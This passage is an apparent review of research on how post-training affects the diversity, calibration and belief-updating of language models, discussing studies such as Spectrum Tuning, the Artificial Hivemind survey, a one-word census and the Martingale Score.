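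Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that training on more examples brings a model's variety closer to that of the data, whether it starts too low or too high. This could explain how broader data restored some of Instruct's variety. Schaffelder and Gatt's *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* also found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several sources can reduce the narrowing.

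The training target also has to be the right one. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), Dang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics raised single-answer accuracy while the chance of solving a problem in several attempts fell rapidly. Later reinforcement learning did not restore that chance. A data set with one worked solution per problem gives a model no examples of other solutions.

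### A null result on style

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that preference training is not responsible for the uniform style of AI writing. The paper describes 17 models, but its main results cover 13. Mahapatra counts 24 features, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", and compares how often they appear in model and human text. Four instruction-tuned models showed no statistically significant difference from their base versions in how far these features departed from human rates.

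This is weak evidence that training has no effect. The average departure rose in three of the four pairs, by 138%, 174% and 1,194%, and fell by 14% in the other. The test did not detect even the thirteenfold increase, so it cannot rule out a large effect. Much of the thirteenfold increase came from one feature, headers, which the small OLMo model used about 2,000 times as often as its human baseline. Only the two Llama pairs included RLHF, according to the study, and the departure rose in one and fell in the other.

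The measure also tracks style rather than variety. A model that wrote the same essay every time could score perfectly if the essay had ordinary punctuation and phrasing. Mahapatra's study and the Olmo 3 results therefore don't contradict each other.

To reduce the stylistic departures, Mahapatra trained small models with a reward for entropy. The version with the strongest reward came closer to human feature frequencies than three commercial models did. But its perplexity was 787, compared with 48 without the reward. A perplexity of 787 means the model was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely ones. Its text may be varied mainly because the model is bad at predicting text.

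### Counting only good answers

Some of the variety that post-training removes wasn't useful, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured diversity only among outputs that met a standard of quality. Models wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on any test input.

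By this measure, preference-trained models were more diverse than supervised ones, by 0.77 standard deviations. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, preference-trained models were less diverse, by 1.31 standard deviations. Preference training made valid programs more alike but produced enough additional ones to raise the overall score.

That overall gain is hard to interpret because a pair with one valid and one invalid program counts as different. If a model can write only one valid program and produces it 10% of the time, about 18% of its pairs count as different. If training raises that rate to 50%, half of its pairs count as different, even though the model has not learned a second program.

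Their test on creative writing avoids this problem. It multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each, so a bad story adds little to the score. Preference-trained models again scored higher than supervised ones, even though their stories were more alike before the adjustment. But the adjustment gives quality a lot of weight. If the quality of every story doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the stories could become 75% less different without lowering the score.

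Counting distinct valid answers avoids both problems. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spectrum Tuning* for 22 tasks with many correct answers, sampling 100 outputs for each. Given only a description of the task, base models averaged 5.8 distinct valid answers and instruction-tuned models averaged 11.7, because most of the base models' outputs were invalid. When the prompt also included three examples, base models averaged 44.2 and instruction-tuned models 20.7. The base models could therefore produce more distinct valid answers than their instruction-tuned versions, but they needed examples in the prompt to do so. Sorensen and colleagues counted any difference in text as a different answer, so some of the answers could differ only in wording.

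Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing came from removing errors by measuring diversity among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they considered only correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another, where nearly all the lost semantic diversity came from removing wrong programs.

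These figures apply only to tasks where a program can identify a correct answer. Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. PRISM has no answer key to show which of the lost answers were bad, and the embeddings can't show which opinions disappeared.

Losing variety also changes how much repeated sampling helps. On grade-school mathematics, taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right on 93% of problems, so it had less room to improve, but 16 nearly identical answers also provide little independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

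### Calibration before and after

Several of these studies measured variety but not whether it matched the model's chance of being right. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training and found that calibration had worsened. The Conjecture researchers added this result to their post as evidence that RLHF can reduce entropy after all. By 2024, the survey *RLHF Deciphered* listed loss of calibration among the known limitations of RLHF. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) cited earlier evidence that models trained on preferences tend to be confident whether or not they are accurate.

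More recent measurements show that the loss of calibration depends on the model. Sorensen and colleagues tested three model families on five tasks, such as predicting a person's answers to a values survey from that person's other answers. They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. The table shows the average gap over the five tasks, in percentage points.

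| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Post-training often damages calibration, but it does not have to. Calibration worsened on all five tasks for Gemma and Qwen but improved on four of the five for Llama. This comparison cannot show why Llama's results differed, because the three companies used different data and methods. Nakkiran and colleagues, using a larger set of evaluations, also found poor calibration in many but not all post-trained models.

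These tasks involve predicting people's choices, so they don't measure how well calibrated the models are on factual questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests a related property, whether a model's answers are as varied as the data it should match. In its 2026 experiments on survey answers and computer programs, additional fine-tuning improved this match. A model can match the data's variety and still be miscalibrated about facts, since its answers may be suitably varied but wrong.

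### Training a model to match a distribution

Sorensen and colleagues developed Spectrum Tuning to teach a model to produce a whole range of valid answers in the right proportions. They collected more than 90 tasks, including survey responses, poems in a particular form and random draws from numerical distributions. The training procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and collect its description and many example outputs, along with any inputs they need, such as survey questions.
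2. Put the examples in random order after the description, in one long text.
3. Train the model with the usual fine-tuning loss, but only on the outputs. The description and inputs provide information and are not themselves targets.
4. In 20% of the texts, leave out the description and don't score the first output, because the model has no way to know what the task is.

Suppose a model is predicting how one person will answer a survey question, and 70% of people choose A. If the model hasn't seen any of that person's answers, it minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 70%. When the text includes the person's earlier answers, the model can use them to adjust that probability. The model goes through the data only once, so it is less likely to memorize individual answers and become certain of them.

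Sorensen and colleagues tested the result on seven data sets from outside the training data, most of them about the spread of human opinions and ratings. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each model's probabilities and the target probabilities, where a lower number means a closer match. Averaged over the three model families, the divergence was 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, although they describe the harm as universal. The exception was Llama on a task about drawing from an urn.

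Spectrum Tuning reduced the average divergence to 0.069. Compared with the base models, it improved the match in 10 of the 21 cases, made no significant difference in 10, and worsened it in one. It also raised the number of distinct valid answers per 100 samples to 36.7 with only a description and to 49.2 with a description and three examples. Average calibration error on the five prediction tasks was 3.2 to 3.4 points in all three families.

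In another experiment, Sorensen and colleagues used the same procedure to train base models separately on two sets of 3,900 texts, one from ordinary tests of knowledge and skill and the other from their own collection. Training on the ordinary tests raised the average divergence from 0.083 to 0.111, while training on their own collection left it almost unchanged, at 0.086. Training on questions with one right answer therefore made the models worse at matching distributions even without preference training.

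The damage is at least partly reversible. Applying Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models instead of base models again reduced the average divergence to 0.069. This took about 39,000 training texts, far fewer than the millions of examples in Olmo 3's supervised stage. The result does not show whether the original information survived in the weights, since the new training may have retaught the models to estimate human opinions.

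Instruction-tuned models were also worse at using examples to adapt to a new person or distribution. They were less accurate than base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general tests of ability, where the examples mainly show what kind of answer to give, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong prior expectations that a few examples can't override, but did not test this explanation. On the held-out tasks, models trained with Spectrum Tuning usually did about as well as the base models and sometimes better.

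Spectrum Tuning does not produce a finished assistant. The trained models did about as well as their base models on general benchmarks, and generally worse than the instruction-tuned versions. In a test with human judges, the Gemma version gave more distinct valid answers to one set of open-ended prompts than either the base or instruction-tuned model. On a second set it did no better than the base model, and it often missed specific requirements, such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single reply and covering the full range of replies may be partly incompatible goals. If so, developers might need separate models.

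## How alike the answers of released models are

Few companies publish the checkpoints needed to compare training stages, but anyone can question a released model and tally its answers. Researchers have now done this with more than a hundred models. Their surveys show how similar the answers are but not why, because released models differ in data, size, training methods and sampling settings all at once.

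### Alike within a model, alike between models

Suppose one model always suggests Luna as a name for a cat, and another always suggests Oliver. The two never agree, and a user has to switch models to get a second name. If each model instead suggested Luna half the time and Oliver half the time, they would agree half the time, and a user could get the other name by asking the same model again. The pooled answers are half Luna and half Oliver in both cases.

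Two models can give the same answer almost every time only if each nearly always repeats its own answer. But each model could consistently repeat a different answer, so repetition within models is not evidence of similarity between them.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gave leading models prompts such as a request for a story about a well-known chemist. Ten samples from a single model contained an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model, but the models differed in which names they favored.

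### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known survey, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), found both kinds of similarity. It collected 26,070 open-ended requests from logs of real chatbot conversations, put 100 of them to more than 70 models, and reported 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, with a top-p of 0.9, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step. The survey then turned every response into an embedding and measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

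For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's own responses was above 0.8. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, but it would be one if the models had nothing in common.

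They do not claim to know why, and mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

### How much of the similarity is real

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to three parts of this evidence.

Schaeffer and colleagues start with its most famous example. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings appeared to show two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with 15 newer models and found that such a plot captures only 25% to 41% of the variation. Clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found between 4 and 52 groups, depending on the method and topic. They also had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses they collected and in 90.2%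 of 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the shared set. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

The answers still look alike after this correction to the description, because responses are more concentrated when one idea appears in 90% of them than they would be if split evenly between two clusters.

The second and more important objection is that the baseline compares responses to different requests. Such responses share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is a pair of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and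 that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two responses share an idea.

Some similarity remains under this test. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of same-request comparisons exceeded 0.8, two to three times the new baseline rate. The ratio is rough because the 61% seems to come from averages within single models, while the baseline uses individual pairs from a pool of 43 models. The baseline may also be too high if models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured their newer models in the original way, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, so whatever the measure detects was still present in later releases.

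The original study also had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may be faithfully copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of them. The count of eight models per cluster is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Complete mixing would give about 22, but nobody knows what number to expect from independent writers.

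Jiang and colleagues had tried a sampling method meant to increase diversity, saw little improvement, and argued for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues' last objection is that the sampling method had never been shown to work, and that rewording the prompt does increase diversity as measured by embeddings. The results were weaker when they checked the ideas themselves. Among the responses a labeler could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

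*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides some of the missing human data by comparing models with people who answered the same prompts in several languages. It finds that individual models repeat themselves, as measured by three embedding methods and by a method based on words alone. The gap between models and people depended more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language itself.

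### One word at a time

Asking for one-word answers avoids most of the argument about embeddings, because it is easy to check whether two words match. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", repeating each prompt eight times per model. Across all the models, 95% of the trees were oaks, 95% of the tools were hammers and 92% of the flowers were roses. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and the median share of the top answer across all categories was 58%. Some categories had no clear favorite. For example, honesty was the most common virtue, with 23% of the answers.

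Models that avoided the top answer mostly chose the same alternative. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

Parikh scored each model by how rare its answers were among the other models' answers. The score is the average of −log₂ of each answer's share of the other models' answers, with a small correction for answers no other model gave. A score one bit higher means that a model's answers are half as common among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, at 5.30.

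| Type of model | Number | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona- and community-tuned | 6 | 2.50 |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
| Search-grounded | 1 | 2.03 |
| Chinese labs | 27 | 1.59 |
| Enterprise | 7 | 1.56 |
| US frontier labs | 53 | 1.54 |

Heavily post-trained assistants from large companies were the most conventional, wherever the company was based. The type of training seems to matter more than the company's country, although the smaller models also differ from these assistants in size and age.

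Trends over time depended on the developer. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from release to release. Claude did too, until some of its fifth-generation models moved away from the common answers. Parikh found no clear overall trend across the six largest developers after comparing small models and flagships separately.

Comparing two DeepSeek models comes closest to isolating the effect of training. Both descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 scored 1.61, while V3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, scored 3.23. So training after the base model can make a model much less conventional. About two thirds of the difference disappeared when Parikh requested temperature 0, which suggests that the later training mostly widened the spread of sampled answers.

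Service settings also matter. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning. Of the 105 services, 47 did not apply the requested temperature of 0.

Claude Fable 5 is an example of a model whose answers are uniform but unusual. Asked to name a cheese and a fruit, it answered "gouda" and "mango" eight times out of eight, while the usual answers were cheddar and apple. A test that measured only repetition would group it with the most conventional models.

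For 20 of the census's categories, psychologists had already recorded the first example that came to people's minds. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's, and models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people said oak. The difference remains when each model gets a single vote. On the 14 categories with complete human data, the models' votes were as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, and the people's were as varied as an even split among 8.9. The tasks don't match exactly, because the people were listing as many examples as they could. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

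### Opinion surveys

Large polls show how much people disagree on questions of opinion. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans and measured the probability that nine models gave each option. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%. It chose approval of Joe Biden with near certainty, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups. The Conjecture researchers' four prompts had not revealed this narrowing.

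The multiple-choice format can mislead. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models a US census survey and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Many models favored whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers randomized the order, the models' answers were close to uniformly random. A model that assigns 99% probability to option A may therefore have no settled opinion. Santurkar and colleagues did check that their results held when they reordered the options.

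Later surveys still find too little variation in models' answers. *Machine Bias* (2025) reports that models' answers to opinion polls vary little on each topic and are strongly biased, but that the bias changes unpredictably between topics. That pattern is hard to explain if a model has simply adopted the outlook of one social group. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 responses to each description of a person or situation and found less variation in instruction-tuned models than among human respondents. *Beyond Averages* (2026) replicated a shopping survey and found that several models tracked which offers people preferred but captured little of the variation between individuals.

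The opposite error also occurs. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models gave rare options too much probability in a simulated survey of security experts.

A model can also describe disagreement among people that its own answers don't show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities with which a model picks each option from the percentages it gives when asked how a population would answer. Earlier work cited in the paper found that these percentages were closer to the real ones than the probabilities were. Asking for percentages is therefore the better way to simulate a poll.

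### Fewer claims than a web search

Uniform answers could also narrow what people learn about a subject. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests per topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. They measured diversity as the exponential of the entropy of the claims across these groups, so a model that spreads its claims evenly over 1,000 groups scores 1,000. They trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar fraction of what its source could produce.

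Every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The search results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 averaged by GPT-5, the most diverse model. Giving models web pages to use raised their diversity substantially. Newer releases were also more diverse in every family except Qwen, a better trend than in the census for several of the same developers. The two results are compatible, because a model can make a wider range of claims in its essays and still answer "oak" when asked to name a tree.

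Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because larger models memorize more. Smaller models may also make more mistakes, which would add to their variety because the measure counts false claims too. Web search gave more varied claims than the models did, but some of the extra claims may likewise be wrong.

### Where shared answers could come from

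Models can become alike without any reward for agreement. Suppose that internet text compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a thief 40%. Two companies that train on this text will both get models that split 60/40, because that split minimizes the pre-training loss, and the two models will give the same answer 52% of the time. If each company's post-training then sharpens the split to 98/2 in favor of the river, the models will give the same answer 96% of the time, although neither company has seen the other's model or used a consistency objective. Raters who share a taste for familiar text would push both models in this direction.

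Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for these shared preferences in base models. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B completed "time is a" in many ways. When they added a chatbot-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3 did so 76% of the time. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Models can therefore be repetitive before any post-training, though different models sometimes repeat different metaphors.

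Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty were metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test, yet the model came to favor one comparison for most of those topics. Adding one example of the favored comparison raised its share of the answers to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies convergence but cannot introduce it. The claim that it cannot introduce convergence is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, and commercial training sets contain millions of examples.

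Parikh's tests of open models suggest that shared answers come partly from pretraining and partly from later training. Base models given about six common answers already ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word, and after supervised fine-tuning it produced the word 14% of the time.

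Word frequencies alone don't explain the pattern. The top answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% instead of 63%. Models may have learned how often people give a particular example of a category, such as an oak for a tree, which word counts don't measure. Recent pre-training data also contain text written by chatbots, so a base model may have learned some of its preferences from post-trained models.

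None of these surveys compares models that had consistency training with otherwise similar models that did not, so they cannot show how much the training contributes to the similarity of models' answers.

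## Whether trained models still change their minds

Researchers need to test whether a model updates on evidence separately from whether its answers are consistent. A model that gives the same answer every time may still revise it when new evidence arrives, and a model may ignore evidence in every sample even though its answers vary. Updating is difficult to test because researchers seldom know how far a piece of evidence should have moved a model pre-trained on internet text. They can only estimate how strong its first belief was and how reliable it should consider the evidence.

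### A world where the right belief is known

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, got around this problem by training small language models from scratch on text games they designed. In each game an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit, and two tools lie beside it, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a few games the rule has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed attempt produces only the word "nothing", so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed rule.

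If the rule changes in a share v of games, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key:

π(k) = v / [v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k]

The 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. When v is 5%, the odds that the rule has changed start at 1:19. Each failure multiplies them by five, because failure is certain if the rule has changed and has a 20% chance if it hasn't. After one, two and three failures, the odds are 5:19, 25:19 and 125:19, or probabilities of 21%, 57% and 87%. On the last possible attempt, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π passes 44%. An ideal player therefore switches to the hammer after the key has failed twice.

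The models first learned from 9 million games played by a program that switched tools with probability π(k). Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded only leaving the room in time, with no KL penalty and no reward for agreement. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer over the key.

| Situation | Probability that the rule has changed | Base models | After reinforcement learning |
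|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Rule changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| Rule changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

The base models hedged almost exactly as the evidence warranted. After reinforcement learning, they hedged less and chose the better bet more often in each situation, even when that meant abandoning the familiar tool. At the 5% rate, a second failure raised the use of the hammer by 34 points before reinforcement learning and 67 points after. The models therefore became more uniform within each situation but also more responsive to differences between situations.

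This came with worse calibration. After two failures, the trained models chose the hammer 77% of the time, though the rule had changed in only 57% of such cases, so their choices no longer reflected how uncertain they should be. Training did not reward them for preserving that information. On a last attempt after two failures, always using the hammer wins 57% of the time, while splitting the choice 56/44 wins only 47%.

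### When the right move is rare

In further experiments, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made switching rare in the pre-training data by mixing in games from a player that kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When switches made up 1 in 23 of the decisions after two failures, the models learned to switch during reinforcement learning in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts. When switches made up 1 in 232 or fewer, the models didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs. Those runs reduced the already small probability that the base models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. Training could reward only what the models tried, and they tried the key, which usually worked.

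Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. Successful runs seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. In one run, the model never tried the other tool for one of the rules during training, yet its switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would succeed by calculating, before training, the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. Only these groups push the model toward the hammer, because the algorithm, a form of GRPO, compares the attempts within a group. If each attempt switches in time and wins with probability q, a group of N attempts contains such a win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Summing this over every group in the run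 gives the expected number. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when this number was about 35, about a one in ten chance when it was 10, and about a nine in ten chance when it was 80.

The number of groups explains a result that the total number of attempts cannot. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded when each group had four attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when each had 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems. At a 5% rate of change, the rule changed in about 20 of them, so at most about 20 groups could succeed, whatever their size. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs to 10 of 10. Extra training also helped runs learn some of the rare switches. With four or eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

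Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more flexible or more rigid, depending on how often the right revision already succeeds. So diversity does affect updating. If supervised fine-tuning makes a useful revision very rare, later reinforcement learning may remove it, although nobody has tested that sequence in these games.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this setup. A strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the only evidence they received was the failure of their own actions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on single decisions from the game. The model switched more readily after one failure once it had been post-trained. The final version switched 95% of the time for rules it held weakly and 74% of the time for rules it held strongly. No one knows the right rate for a model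 with real pre-training, so switching more often does not necessarily mean updating better.

### Updates that a model's belief predicts

Outside such games, researchers can still check whether models follow a general rule of rational belief. Suppose a reasoner gives answer A a probability of 70% and is about to consult a record that would contradict A 10% of the time if A is true and 70% of the time if it is false. There is a 28% chance that the record will contradict A, lowering the belief to 25%, and a 72% chance that it will support A, raising the belief to 87.5%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 70%, the same as the starting belief. Under this rule, called the martingale property, evidence can move a belief either way, but nobody should be able to predict the average direction from the belief itself.

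He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this with a regression across many questions:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here b_prior is the belief before a step of reasoning, Δb is the change during it, and ε is the error. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational reasoner and is positive if beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. At a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% rises by 6 percentage points more per step, on average, than one that starts at 20%.

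The tests covered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned step by step under three kinds of system prompt, which makes 54 setups across the three tasks. The score was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and about 0.10 for the disputed opinions. The reported average for paper decisions is 0.086, but this matches the table of results only if negative scores are counted as positive. With the negative signs kept, the average is 0.057.

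All three negative scores came from paper decisions under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, where one would expect the most entrenchment. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

The result is harder to interpret because GPT-4o estimated the beliefs from the text. It was given a model's whole chain of reasoning and told to assign a probability at each step, including one for the time before the reasoning started, using its own assessment as an independent observer. The starting belief was therefore GPT-4o's, and the score partly measures how much an argument changed GPT-4o's assessment. Two people who each rated about 20 problems agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they followed the same instructions. Random errors in the ratings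 are a smaller concern because they push the score below zero. If the first probability is too high by accident, the change that follows looks too low.

A positive score can also occur when a model's first estimates are too cautious. Suppose the facts in a model's memory justify 80% on some questions and 20% on others, but its quick first estimates are 70% and 30%. Careful reasoning then raises its estimates by 10 points on the first group and lowers them by 10 on the second. The score is 20/40, or 0.5, far above anything in the study, although the model ends with the beliefs its facts justify. The forecasting results are evidence against this explanation, because setups with scores further from zero made worse forecasts, and correcting excess caution should have improved them. However, this is a correlation across setups, and even the best setups barely beat answering 50% every time.

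The Martingale Score also misses plain rigidity, because a model that never changes any belief has Δb = 0 on every question and so gets a perfect score of zero. The score detects a model moving further toward the opinion it already held as it reasons. He and colleagues gave the models no new outside evidence during the reasoning. They also compared released models without testing any of them before and after a stage of training, so the study can't show whether post-training causes this pattern. DeepSeek R1, which had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, was significantly less prone to this pattern than the others.

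### Instruction tuning and supplied documents

Goyal, Baek and colleagues found that instruction tuning can make a model rely less on a document in its prompt when the document conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it stores in its weights. They named this effect context-parametric inversion, and it is the opposite of what developers expect from the tuning. As *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarizes the researchers' explanation, the model already knows the answer in many training examples, so the updates mostly strengthen what it remembers. Enough examples that it can answer without needing the document teach it to use the document less.

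The data may encourage this in another way. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction data sets and found that few of their examples depended on the context supplied. It proposes that models learn from such data to give less weight to what the user has written.

A newer paper, *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradicted well-known facts. Some prompts stated the false claim in one sentence, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others expanded the claim into a short passage, such as one about Messi being drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim.

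| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare claim but hardly more resistant to a passage. Every claim was false, so the added resistance was an improvement here, but the test can't show whether the tuned models would also reject a short, true correction. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that relying more on context helps with some tasks and hurts with others, so relying on it less isn't in itself rigidity. The models' acceptance of the passages is harder to defend, because the extra sentences added invented detail and no source, which gave the models no better evidence for the claim.

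Pandere and colleagues also found that largely the same attention heads controlled how much the models relied on the prompt versus memory before and after tuning, and that only the heads' influence had changed. Suppressing five of these heads made the base models follow false claims 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training weakened the effect of hints but left the mechanism behind that effect in place.

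### First answers and criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured stubbornness and deference in the same experiment. They asked a model to pick a city's latitude from two options, told it a second model's answer and accuracy, and let it choose again. The second model was fictitious, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. In half of the conditions the first model could see its earlier answer, and in the other half they replaced that answer with "xx".

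Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Part of this gap is harmless, because a model that samples a new answer may get a different one by chance. But when the adviser offered no opinion, seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 21 points more than the evidence justified, so the model was treating its own guess as evidence. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%).

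A model can therefore vary its answers between conversations and still be stubborn within each one. If it answers A in 70% of conversations and B in 30%, a survey of new conversations will show plenty of diversity, but whichever answer it gives first in a conversation may become hard to change.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 70% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 50%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have on average, which would lower it to 18% in this example. Agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

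Gemma's excessive deference was clearest when the adviser was no more accurate than a coin flip. Such advice carries no information, yet Gemma usually adopted it unless its confidence in the hidden answer was above 77%. When the adviser was 60% accurate, Gemma usually adopted the advice if its confidence was below 92%, whereas a rational reasoner would do so only below 60%. For a 70% accurate adviser, Gemma's threshold was 96%, compared with 70% for a rational reasoner.

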